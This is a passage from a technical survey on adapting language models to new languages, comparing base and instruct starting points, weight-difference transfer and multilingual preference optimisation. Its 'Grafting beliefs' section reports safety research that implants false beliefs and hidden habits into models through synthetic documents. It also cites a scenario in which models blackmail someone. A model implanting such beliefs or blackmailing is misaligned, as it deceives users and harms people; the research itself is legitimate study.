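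| English and Basque instructions | 54.3 / 915 | 61.0 / 1008 | 57.5 / 936 |
| Basque text | – | – | 62.7 / 942 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 60.9 / 1017 | 59.4 / 1005 | 64.2 / 1038 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 59.0 / 985 | 59.5 / 982 | 63.7 / 1050 |
| Basque text, both sets of instructions | 61.2 / 1025 | 60.7 / 1022 | 64.2 / 1050 |

When the mixture included Basque text and instructions, models trained from the instruct model beat those trained from either base model every time. They led those trained from the English base by 3 to 5 points on benchmarks. In the arena, they led by 65 Elo points with Basque instructions alone, but by only 21 with English instructions and 25 with both. The published 90 per cent intervals overlap for the two smaller leads. A 25-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of comparisons, so Basque speakers would often have noticed little difference.

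Two reading tests account for about two fifths of the benchmark lead. After training on both sets of instructions, the model built from the instruct version scored 83.0 on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, against 74.9 for the one built from the English base. On EusReading, which uses official Basque language exams, the scores were 61.9 and 53.1. The instruct model already read Basque better at the outset, scoring 73.9 on Belebele against the base model's 61.6. In school mathematics, it began 19 points ahead but finished only 2 ahead. Training on sampled instructions evidently gave the base model most of the mathematical skill it lacked, but not the reading skill.

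Basque text helped most on the benchmarks. By itself it raised the instruct model's average from 51.8 to 62.7, while Basque instructions alone raised it to 56.8. In the arena, voters rated the same two versions almost equally, at 942 and 918. The Basque instructions still depended on the text, because the model that translated them had learned Basque from it. Mixing English instructions with the Basque text added almost 100 arena points.

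The best version used Basque text and both sets of instructions. It scored 62.4 per cent on the nine benchmarks that could also be run on closed commercial models, compared with 50.8 for Llama 3.1 Instruct, and 1050 in the arena, compared with 722. Teaching the language in a separate stage did not help. With English instructions, the English base model trained on everything at once and the Basque base model trained in two stages both averaged 60.9.

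Sainz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on Basque text and English instructions. Its average on the nine benchmarks rose from 68.1 to 77.5 per cent. Its score on questions about Basque culture rose from 53.5 to 77.7, above GPT-4o's 74.8, while its MMLU score hardly changed. In the arena it scored 1141, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1153 and behind GPT-4o's 1188. The result shows that the recipe works at 70B, but they had no 70B version that started from a base model, so they could not test whether starting from the instruct model is still better at that size.

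### The price in English and Spanish

Four of the tests exist in Basque, English and Spanish. The next table shows the average of the published scores on those four before and after training. The two models from Meta were trained on Basque text and both sets of instructions. The Basque base model had already been trained on the text, so it was trained only on the instructions.

| Starting model | Basque | English | Spanish |
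|---|---|---|---|
| English base | 48.0 → 60.4 | 73.0 → 76.4 | 65.9 → 69.4 |
| Basque base | 57.7 → 60.8 | 70.8 → 76.0 | 64.2 → 69.0 |
| Instruct | 57.8 → 64.9 | 82.5 → 78.9 | 76.8 → 73.0 |

The instruct model lost 3 to 4 points in both English and Spanish, while the base models gained in all three languages. Sainz and colleagues attribute the losses to competition between languages for the model's capacity. The instruct model still finished highest in every language because it had started so far ahead. On these figures, the losses justify protecting an instruct model during training, but not starting from the base instead.

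The base models' gains came largely from English instructions. When the English base model was trained only on Basque text and Basque instructions, its average score fell by 3.6 points in English and 1.2 in Spanish.

Including English instructions in the training mixture also preserved some of the instruct model's existing abilities. This is a form of replay, in which training on a new kind of data also includes some of the old kind. The model's score on English school mathematics fell from 87.2 to 68.4 per cent after training on Basque text alone, but only to 81.2 per cent when the mixture included English instructions and to 84.8 per cent with both sets of instructions. The protection did not extend to XStoryCloze, a test of picking the right ending for a story. There, the English score barely changed after training on text alone but fell from 83.5 to 74.1 per cent when Sainz and colleagues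 added both sets of instructions.

The larger model lost less of its English and Spanish performance. After training on Basque text and English instructions, the 8B instruct model dropped 4.7 points in English and 4.1 in Spanish on these four tests. The 70B model dropped 1.6 points in English and stayed about the same in Spanish.

### How far the Basque result reaches

The base versions learned from a million answers sampled from the instruct model. This only approximates Meta's post-training, which also included preference optimisation. The English base trained on English instructions is therefore probably not equivalent to Llama 3.1 Instruct, though Sainz and colleagues left it out because they treated the two as equivalent. With the same Basque text and English instructions, the version built from the English base scored 85.9 on Belebele in English, and the version built from the instruct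 model scored 91.0.

The experiment shows that a finished instruct model was a better starting point than a base model trained to copy it, which is useful to someone choosing which of the two to download. It does not settle whether instruction tuning should generally come before adding a language, because a team that could give both models equally good post-training might find no difference.

Training on the sampled instructions mostly preserved the instruct model's existing behavior, since that model had generated the answers, but it gave the base model new material to learn from.

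Sainz and colleagues did no preference optimisation, so the versions that started from a base model have had none. DPO in Basque might therefore help those versions more than one that inherits Meta's preference training, and a lead of 25 arena points would not be hard to erase. Each version also comes from a single training run, but the training settings are unlikely to have favoured the instruct start, because the team chose them mainly on the Basque base.

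Llama 3.1 Instruct was also already fairly capable in Basque. Its English post-training may be much less useful for a language it cannot process at all. According to the study's limitations section, the conclusions may not hold for languages with far fewer resources than Basque.

### Projects that put the language first

In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2025) followed the usual order in Basque, starting from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. They trained it for four passes on about 1.5 billion tokens of freely licensed Basque text and included English as a fifth of the mixture to limit forgetting. The resulting model, Llama-eus, averaged 61.2 per cent on 12 Basque benchmarks, up from 48.8, and lost about 2 points in English.

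They then used LoRA to train Llama-eus on 518,000 machine-translated instructions and ran DPO on about 61,000 translated UltraFeedback pairs. A native speaker rated each model's answers to 100 requests.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then DPO | 2 | 25 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, then SFT | 14 | 34 | 52 |
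| Llama-eus, then SFT | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| Llama-eus, then SFT and DPO | 30 | 37 | 33 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 91 of the same questions correctly in English, so its difficulty was with Basque. DPO on Basque preference pairs did not fix this, because the model had few good Basque answers for DPO to make more likely, as with raw base models in English. The model that had learned Basque first had better answers for DPO to reinforce.

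With 100 requests and one rater, the 7-point gain and the 4-point loss from DPO could both be due to chance. The gap between 30 and 6 is much less likely to be. Corral and colleagues conclude that alignment should start from a model adapted to the target language. Sainz and colleagues' results support this, since unmodified Llama 3.1 Instruct came last in their arena by a wide margin. But Corral and colleagues never gave the instruct model any Basque text, so their experiment is not evidence against starting from it.

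Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, started from Poro 34B, a base model whose original pretraining included 129 billion Finnish tokens out of a trillion. They trained it on 4,692 English conversations plus varying amounts of data that Poro itself had translated into Finnish, and tested it on 510 IFEval requests translated into Finnish.

When fine-tuned on English conversations alone, Poro followed 31.4 per cent of the Finnish instructions but wrote only 47 per cent of its replies in Finnish. Adding about 400 Finnish conversations raised the share of replies in Finnish to 90 per cent and the share of instructions followed to 32.7 per cent. With the full Finnish set, which is ten times larger, these shares rose to 95.7 and 34.5 per cent. A model that already knows a language apparently needs few examples to learn when to use it. Of the 22 replies that the language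 detector still rejected, 19 mixed Finnish with another language.

DPO then raised Finnish accuracy to 36.7 per cent with English pairs, 36.0 with translated Finnish pairs and 37.8 with both. Zosa and colleagues recommend using both. But in the SFT runs, doubling the small Finnish set from 10 to 20 per cent of the translations lowered accuracy by 4 points, for no obvious reason. If runs vary that much, the order of the three DPO results could easily change.

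*Dicta-LM 3.0* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent example, trained three base models from different developers on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew and 30 billion of English. The averages below cover six tests in Hebrew and three in English.

| Base model | Hebrew | English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 66.0 → 72.5 | 76.1 → 74.8 |
| Nemotron Nano v2, 12B | 53.7 → 66.5 | 73.3 → 73.8 |
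| Qwen3, 1.7B | 43.3 → 51.5 | 58.2 → 60.2 |

English performance held up well when English made up a quarter of the mixture. The smallest model's English gain came entirely from one science test, where its score rose by 11.8 points, while its scores on the other two tests fell. Its English data included material from a post-training dataset written out as plain text, which may explain the rise.

Shmidman and colleagues then had to rebuild everything that comes with a released instruct model. They used 1.5 million conversations for ordinary chat, half of them in Hebrew, and about 260,000 preference pairs. Versions that reason before answering had their own SFT data, and two of the three sizes also went through GRPO on about 46,000 tasks that a program could score, including adding vowel marks to Hebrew text. Some of the preference pairs fixed a fault particular to bilingual assistants, in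 which the model would read a long search result in the other language and then continue in that language.

The English scores show that the developer's post-training is hard to replace. The 24B chat model scored below Mistral's own Mistral Small 3.1 on seven of ten tests, including 60.8 against 67.9 on MATH and 31.1 against 41.2 on AlpacaEval 2, though it followed checkable instructions better. The reasoning version beat Mistral's model on all ten, but its reasoning data came from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. A language-first project can outperform the original instruct model if it has a strong teacher and enough computing power, which few teams working on small languages have. Shmidman and colleagues did not train Mistral's instruct model on the Hebrew text, so we can't tell whether it would have been a better starting point than the base model.

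### Contrary results and the danger of plain text

In contrast, a direct comparison in Chinese favoured the base model. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) applied the same Chinese pretraining and then the same SFT to the base and instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B, an older model from Mistral. On three reported benchmarks, the model trained from the base version scored 55.0, 53.0 and 69.6 per cent, compared with 52.7, 51.7 and 67.6 per cent for the one trained from the instruct version. The paper recommends starting from the base.

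Before the Chinese training, base Mixtral scored 54.6, 51.6 and 69.0 on the three tests, so the training raised its scores by at most 1.4 points. The instruct version started at 54.0, 51.6 and 70.4. It was 1.4 points ahead of the base on one test, level on another and slightly behind on the third, so its post-training gave it little advantage on these benchmarks. Llama 3.1 Instruct, by contrast, started 3.4 points ahead of its base in Basque. The benefit of starting from an instruct model may depend on whether it already outperforms its base on the tasks in question.

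The training order also differed. Sainz and colleagues mixed instructions into the Basque text, whereas Mixtral-Instruct was trained for a long stage on plain Chinese text before it was trained on instructions again. In the Basque study, the instruct model scored almost 100 arena points lower when trained on plain text alone. Training order can't explain the whole disagreement, because even that version averaged 62.7 on Basque benchmarks, against 61.4 for the Basque base model. But most of that difference came from school mathematics, and the two models scored nearly the same on the other tests.

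*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that continued pretraining on plain text made instruct models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families forget how to follow instructions. It recommends training the base model first. *InstructionCP* (2024) reports that plain pretraining on Traditional Chinese badly impaired the chat ability of Llama 3 Instruct. Before this training, the model answered 9 per cent of Chinese prompts in Chinese. Plain pretraining raised the share to 49 per cent, and a modified form of pretraining designed for instruct models raised it to 99 per cent. After the modified pretraining, the model still answered English prompts in English.

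In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) adapted OLMo 2 Instruct to five languages with very little text online: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They trained it on 200 million tokens of plain text in each language, without instructions or a chat template. On English tests of chat and instruction following, the 7B model lost an average of 34.1 per cent of its score and the 13B model lost 32.3 per cent.

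Their remedy is to freeze the weights that matter most for the existing abilities. They run 500 examples from OLMo 2's own instruction data through the model and score each weight θᵢⱼ by its size and by how active its input is:

sᵢⱼ = |θᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Xⱼ holds the values of input feature j across the examples. The sum of the scores in each column of the weight matrix shows how much the model relies on that column's feature. Training then leaves the highest-scoring half of the columns unchanged and updates the rest. Yamaguchi and colleagues freeze whole columns because freezing scattered individual weights disrupts how a layer transforms its input.

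This cut the losses on chat and instruction following to 5.9 per cent for the 7B model and 4.7 per cent for the 13B model. The 7B model also did better in the new languages than with ordinary full training, as did the 13B model on most tests. Freezing random parts of the model led to larger losses of 18.0 and 15.1 per cent. A method related to LoRA lost 9.0 and 6.1 per cent, but learned less of the new language. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not train the base versions of OLMo 2, so their results show how to reduce the losses when starting from an instruction-tuned model, but not whether it is better to start there than from the base model.

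### What developers did in 2026

*Jais 3* is the most ambitious example of starting from instruction-tuned models. Its team took six finished K2 Horizon models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them in Arabic and English. To limit forgetting, they replayed K2 Horizon's training data, including worked reasoning and records of tool use. Natural Arabic text made up about 19 per cent of the pretraining mixture, and translated or synthetic Arabic about 38 per cent. The team then applied SFT, a short preference-optimisation stage and reinforcement learning.

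*Jais 3* reports gains of 9 to 35 points in average Arabic score over the starting models. Those gains reflect both the Arabic text and a complete new round of post-training, and K2 Horizon had already been trained on a good deal of Arabic. The results show that starting from an instruct model can work in models larger than 8B parameters and in a language other than Basque, but they don't show how starting from a base model would have compared.

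Other projects differ in which kind of model they start from. *Typhoon-S* (2026) follows the usual order for Thai. It takes a base model already adapted to the language and turns it into an assistant with light SFT, then training on the model's own answers with guidance from a teacher model. *BYOL* (2026) also starts from a base model but later merges the result with the original instruct model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding Welsh to an existing open model through post-training, and *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) starts continued pretraining from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

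Training on extra text in a language does not always improve a model's performance in it. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) compared Japanese adaptations with the models they came from. Two adaptations, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, scored higher on general tests in Japanese, while two others, built on 32B Qwen models, scored lower. All but one of the adaptations scored higher on questions about Japanese culture.

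None of these 2026 projects reports applying the same language training to both a base model and its instruct version. K2 Horizon would be a good place to try this comparison, since its developers have published intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models, and the Jais team has published its training code and data recipes.

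## Training one model and transferring the change to the other

A base model and its instruct version have the same architecture, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting the base weights from the instruct weights gives the total change from post-training, which a developer can add to another version of the same model. This lets the developer avoid choosing between the two starting models by training the base on something new and then adding the instruct model's post-training without repeating it.

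Suppose a model has only three weights, and someone trains its base version on Basque text.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Instruct model | 1.02 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Base model after Basque text | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Change from post-training | +0.02 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Change from Basque text | 0 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Base model plus both changes | 1.02 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

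The last row is the Basque model plus the post-training change, which equals the instruct model plus the Basque change. Papers present these as two methods, but they differ only when someone scales one of the changes up or down. Training the instruct model directly on Basque text would give different weights, because each training update depends on the weights it starts from.

Adding the two changes assumes that each has the same effect with or without the other, which is nearly true when both are small. Suppose the output depends on the product of two weights, which are 1.00 and 0.50 in the base model. Post-training raises the first weight by 0.02, which alone adds 0.01 to the product. Training on the Basque text raises the second weight by 0.04, which alone adds 0.04. Adding both effects to the original 0.50 gives a prediction of 0.55, but the true product is 1.02 × 0.54 = 0.5508. The error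 of 0.0008 is the product of the two weight changes, 0.02 × 0.04. If both weight changes were ten times larger, their separate effects would also be ten times larger, but the error would be a hundred times larger.

In real models the changes are small. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the gap between base weights W_B and instruct weights W_I as

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|)

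The average ratio was 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the toy model's 0.014, and below 0.05 for every model checked. Because the denominator includes both models, 0.016 means that the average change was about 3 per cent of the average weight. A small change in the weights can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, since this one turns a model that rambles into one that answers.

### Adding post-training to a model that has learned a language

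In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this use of weight differences. They continued pretraining the Llama-2 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the chat vector, their name for the difference in weights between Llama-2-chat and its base. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions on a 10-point scale.

| Starting model and training | Score |
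|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, SFT | 6.13 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, SFT | 6.46 |
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 |
| Base, Chinese text, SFT, chat vector | 7.37 |

The second and fourth models were trained on the same text and the same SFT data, about 80,000 examples plus some translation and summarisation. Training the base model and then adding the chat vector gave the better result. In a separate 7B experiment, adding the vector also preserved English ability. The model with Chinese SFT scored 1.64 on the English questions, compared with 7.04 for the model with the chat vector and 7.91 for the original chat model. These results come from one judge and a short test, with no human ratings.

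The post-training change can also transfer between generations of a model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the post-training change from Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They report that the resulting model surpassed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, tested the idea on languages with much less text. They started from Llama-eus, the Llama 3.1 8B base model that the same team had adapted to Basque, and computed

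W_new = W_Llama-eus + α · (W_instruct − W_base)

with α = 1. For comparison, they trained both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama-eus on 261,000 translated instructions mixed with some English ones. Native speakers judged the Basque answers to 100 requests, and GPT-4o judged the English ones.

| Model | Correct answers, Basque | Good Basque | Correct answers, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15 | 37 | 81 |
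| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then SFT | 45 | 58 | 77 |
| Llama-eus, then SFT | 42 | 76 | 63 |
| Llama-eus plus the post-training change | 69 | 79 | 76 |

Adding the post-training change worked much better than the SFT and needed no Basque instructions. But the instruct model in the second row never saw plain Basque text, so the experiment doesn't compare this method with the mixture of text and instructions that worked best for Sainz and colleagues.

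The method also worked in Welsh, where the number of answers GPT-4o judged correct rose from 11 to 73, and in Swahili, where it rose from 12 to 61. English scores stayed level in both cases. Smaller models gained less in Basque, with Llama 3.2 3B rising from 4 to 40 and the 1B model only from 2 to 9. Size isn't the only factor, since Gemma 2 2B rose from 7 to 52. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) also explores merging language-specific base models with instruct models, as an option for communities that lack instruction data.

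### Training the base to improve the instruct model

Wu and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to ordinary SFT in English. They trained the base model on 2,000 instruction examples and added the resulting change to the instruct model. For comparison, they trained the instruct model directly on the same examples. The table shows results averaged over 19 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, and over both full training and LoRA.

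| Model | Instruct, no further training | Instruct, trained directly | Instruct plus change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi 6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Direct training lowered the average score of seven of the 13 language models compared, while transferring the change learned on the base model raised the score of all 13. Direct training did slightly better than transfer on Falcon3 10B and Yi 6B, although Wu and colleagues describe their transfer method as consistently better. Most of the gains are only a point or two.

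Wu and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 1,000 medical examples and applied each change to both models. The change learned on the base model raised the average medical scores of the base and instruct models by 0.6 and 2.7 points, respectively. The change learned on the instruct model lowered them by 0.3 and 0.9 points. If this holds more widely, the base model learned something more useful from the data, and the advantage of transferring its change did not come only from altering the instruct model very little.

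The training curves suggest why. At the start of a run on Qwen3 8B, the instruct model's loss was 22.6 per cent higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. This is the reverse of the Canberra example, probably because the instruct model already had a firm way of answering that conflicted with the new examples. Large early updates would overwrite some of what the developer had taught. By the end of training, the losses were only 2.4 per cent apart.

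The approach also works with preference optimisation, though the evidence is slight. Wu and colleagues ran DPO on 1,000 mathematics pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 54.8 without DPO, 54.6 when they trained it directly, and 55.4 when they trained the base model and transferred the change to it.

### Grafting beliefs

Safety researchers sometimes need a model with a particular false belief or hidden habit to study its effects. They generate synthetic documents, such as news articles and company reports, that treat the belief as true, and train a model on them as plain text. Ideally, they would train on the documents before post-training, but then they would have to repeat post-training for every new set of documents. They usually train the finished instruct model instead.

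Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, published in October, compare this shortcut with what they call grafting:

Direct: Δ = argmin L(θ_instruct + Δ; D), final model = θ_instruct + Δ

Graft: Δ = argmin L(θ_base + Δ; D), final model = θ_instruct + Δ

θ stands for a model's weights, D for the documents and L for the next-token loss. Δ is usually a set of LoRA weights. The final model is built on the instruct version either way, and the only difference is which model Δ was learned on.

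They trained four habits, including self-promotion and concern for animal welfare, into Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. An LLM judge scored how clearly each habit showed in answers to 200 requests ("expression" in the table). The documents also mentioned an invented company and its AI model, and "target belief" is the probability the trained model gave that these were real.

Two other measures capture unintended damage. For separation, the model assigns each person, company or thing a probability of being real. Separation is the average probability for real ones minus the average for made-up ones that the documents never mention. Decisiveness is based on the model's choices between pairs drawn from 500 items. It is the average of |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other, so a model that chooses at random scores zero. All values are out of 100.

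| Model | Expression | Target belief | Separation | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 24.5 | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 60.9 | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, graft | 53.6 | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unchanged | 27.2 | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 74.6 | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, graft | 42.5 | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 |

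Both methods installed the belief, but direct training also made the models more likely to accept unrelated false claims. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real after direct training, 25 per cent after grafting and 1 per cent before either method was used.

On Llama, grafting had only a small advantage over direct training. It caused about a quarter of the loss in decisiveness that direct training did, but only a third of the increase in expression, so the damage to preferences relative to the increase in expression was nearly the same. The advantage was clearer on Qwen3-14B, where grafting produced 80 per cent of the increase in expression with 65 per cent of the loss in decisiveness and 32 per cent of the loss in separation.

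A second experiment deals with this problem by matching the strength of the belief. Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B five false facts and compared the graft with an early checkpoint of the direct run, chosen because its belief was about as strong (84.2, against 81.8 for the graft). Grafting did far less harm. The average capability score was 78.9 for the unchanged model, 78.1 for the graft and 66.3 for the direct checkpoint. Decisiveness was 60.1 for the graft and 33.1 for the direct checkpoint.

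Experiments on OLMo 3 32B show when this vulnerability appears. Nutter and colleagues trained separate LoRA weights on the checkpoint before instruction tuning and on the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training, then applied each set to every checkpoint in the same line. The final Instruct model's decisiveness was 61.3 with no added weights, 63.4 with weights from the earliest checkpoint, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with the others. Separation followed the same pattern.

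Distance between checkpoints can't explain this, because the SFT checkpoint is closer to the final model than the pretrained one is. Most of the vulnerability seems to appear during SFT, before any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. The grafted model expressed the habit less strongly than the directly trained one, scoring 42.4 against 57.0. The test also covers only one habit in one model family.

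### Where addition fails

Adding the post-training change can make a model answer in English instead of the language it was adapted to. When Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to another Chinese adaptation of Llama, only 65 per cent of its answers to the general questions and 21 per cent of its answers to a set of safety questions were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised both figures to almost 100 per cent, but the score for general answers fell from 7.07 to 4.61. When they did Chinese SFT first and then added half the vector, the model scored 7.89 and nearly always answered in Chinese. Sarasua and colleagues found a milder trade-off in Basque. Reducing α from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of answers in good Basque from 79 to 88 per cent, but the model followed instructions best when α was 1.

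Adding the two changes together also can't restore an ability that one of them has destroyed. Sarasua and colleagues repeated their experiment with a base model trained only on Basque text, without the English text that had made up a fifth of the mixture. Correct answers in Basque barely changed (70 instead of 72), but in English they fell from 76 to 10, even though the post-training change was the same.

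Chat-format data can be a problem too. Nutter and colleagues trained models on conversations containing bad medical advice, which is known to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Direct training produced such answers 15.0 per cent of the time, while the graft produced them 0.13 per cent of the time. The rate reached 15.8 per cent only when they multiplied the grafted change by 3. One possible reason is that much of a base model's training goes into learning the chat format, which the instruct model has already learned. But Wu and colleagues also used instruction data, and their changes worked well at normal strength. Mathematics scores for Llama 3.1 8B were roughly level for multipliers between 0.7 and 1.5. Testing is needed to find the right strength, but it requires no retraining.

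A graft also predicts imperfectly what would happen if the new data came before post-training. The developers had trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about good values before post-training. Nutter and colleagues tested it in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. After SFT, it did so in 31.5 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent for a control model trained without the documents. Grafting the same change onto the control after SFT cut its rate to 1.2 per cent. SFT had evidently removed most of the documents' effect, and a graft misses that interaction because it only adds the separate changes together.

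Transferring the change is harder if a developer enlarges the vocabulary for a new language, because the input and output layers no longer match. Huang and colleagues had to leave these layers out of the addition for one model. The method also requires a published base model, because its weights must be subtracted to calculate the change.

### Are instruct models harder to change?

Training the instruct model directly on new examples did more harm than training the base model on them and transferring the change, at least when the data were narrow or unlike the developer's own. This was true both for SFT on general instructions and for training on plain documents. It suggests that SFT damaged English instruct models in earlier experiments because the updates disturbed what post-training had built, whatever the quality of the new answers.

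The difficulty varies a lot, though. Direct training improved Llama 3.1 8B about as much as the transferred change did. The format of the data also matters. When Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of every synthetic document, the average probability directly trained Qwen3-14B gave to made-up things being real fell from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, but the trained habits also became weaker. Lowering the learning rate led to a similar trade-off in another of their tests.

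Direct training may also do better than these comparisons suggest. The main direct runs by Wu and by Nutter used only the new data, but in the Basque study, mixing in answers from the instruct model itself protected many of its abilities. An experiment could mix such answers into direct training and compare the result with a transferred change when both models have learned equally much from the new data. This would show how much of the damage can be avoided without training the base model.

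## Instruction tuning and preference optimisation in several languages

Most instruction data and preference pairs are in English. A developer who wants a model to work in several languages has to translate these data or hope that what the model learns in English carries over. Some of it should, because replying to a request and then stopping is much the same behaviour in every language. But English examples don't show when to reply in Finnish, and they cannot teach Finnish to a model that doesn't know it.

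### Instructions in one language

In the Finnish experiments, the base model Poro 34B learned to follow instructions mostly from English conversations, while a few hundred Finnish conversations mainly taught it which language to use. In the Basque arena, the Latxa base model did about equally well after SFT on English or Basque instructions.

Both models had already learned the language. The English Llama 3.1 base model, tuned on Basque instructions but no plain Basque text, did much worse. Instructions therefore transfer well between languages a base model has learned, but they don't replace the plain text it needs to learn a new one.

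An instruct model can already answer, so further SFT can improve it less than a base model and harm it more. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated 20,000 English examples from the SFT data of Olmo 3 into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They used LoRA to train EuroLLM 9B Instruct on either the English set or one translated set, then tested it with EuroEval, a collection of reading, knowledge and language tests. English SFT lowered the average score in the other six languages by just under 2 points, while SFT on translations into the language being tested lowered it by about 3.5. French was the only language in which the translated data did less harm than the English data.

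Pooling all seven languages for SFT made the score losses larger. EuroLLM's English score fell by 0.1 points after SFT on English alone and by 3.9 points after SFT on the pooled set. Scores also fell in languages outside the training data, with average losses of 5 to 8 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish. Because the pooled set was seven times as large, the model also went through seven times as many updates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing languages from that of longer training.

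A multilingual mixture can also help an instruct model. To prepare for a reinforcement-learning experiment in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct a short round of SFT on a small set of 420 multilingual prompts. The larger and much stronger gpt-oss-20b had answered each prompt in two randomly chosen languages. The average over five multilingual benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 30.4, mainly because mathematics rose from 24.9 to 31.2. As in English, SFT seems to help an instruct model when the new answers are clearly better than its own.

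### Preferences learned in English

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to extend preference optimisation beyond English, and studied DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method in 23 languages. Dang and colleagues translated only the prompts, so the answers did not have to be translations. Other groups showed that reward models trained on English preferences could rank answers in other languages fairly well.

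Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in *CROCO*. They started from two instruct models, EuroLLM 9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. Each model answered every translated prompt 64 times, and the English-trained Skywork reward model scored the answers. From each set of 64, Zhang and colleagues chose one pair:

chosen = the answer with the highest reward

rejected = the answer with the reward closest to μ − 2σ

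Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The rule comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot*, which found for English that an answer near this point works better as the rejected answer than the worst one does.

The comparison also included SFT on the translated Olmo 3 answers and SFT on only the highest-scoring of the model's own answers. The table shows the published changes in EuroEval score, averaged over the seven languages. "Single" means that each model was trained on one language and tested in that language, and "pooled" means that the model was trained on all seven.

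| Training | EuroLLM 9B, single | EuroLLM 9B, pooled | Tiny Aya 3B, single | Tiny Aya 3B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's answers | −3.1 | −6.3 | −4.9 | −7.5 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | −0.8 | 0.0 | −6.1 | −7.4 |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

DPO improved EuroLLM in 10 of 14 comparisons, which covered seven languages, each in single-language and pooled settings. For Tiny Aya, the paper's text reports improvements in 11 of 14, but its results tables show only seven, none larger than 0.6 points. DPO did not lower either model's score by more than 1.3 points in any language. SFT on the dataset's answers lowered scores by up to 11.3 points, with the largest drop for Tiny Aya in Italian.

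DPO's main advantage on these tests is that it did little harm. Its gains are small and often depend on a single test. EuroLLM's largest gain, 3.6 points in Italian, comes almost entirely from the Italian version of MMLU, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Its loss of 1.3 points in Spanish comes from a 10.3-point drop on one test, while the other three Spanish tests improved. Without Italian, the average gain from single-language DPO falls from 0.7 points to 0.2.

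EuroLLM's gains are clearer in the written answers that the two LLM judges compared. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and the DPO version beat the starting model in all four. After DPO, EuroEval scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which the pooled training left out.

### Why a ranking can survive a bad translation

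If a translated request contains a clumsy phrase and both of the model's answers repeat it, DPO's updates to that phrase largely cancel, because DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. SFT learns from a single answer and raises the log-probability of every token in it, including the clumsy phrase. Its updates are largest for improbable tokens, and clumsy wording is often improbable.

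Something similar protects the labels. If the English-trained reward model scores every Danish answer too low by the same amount c, the difference between two Danish answers stays the same:

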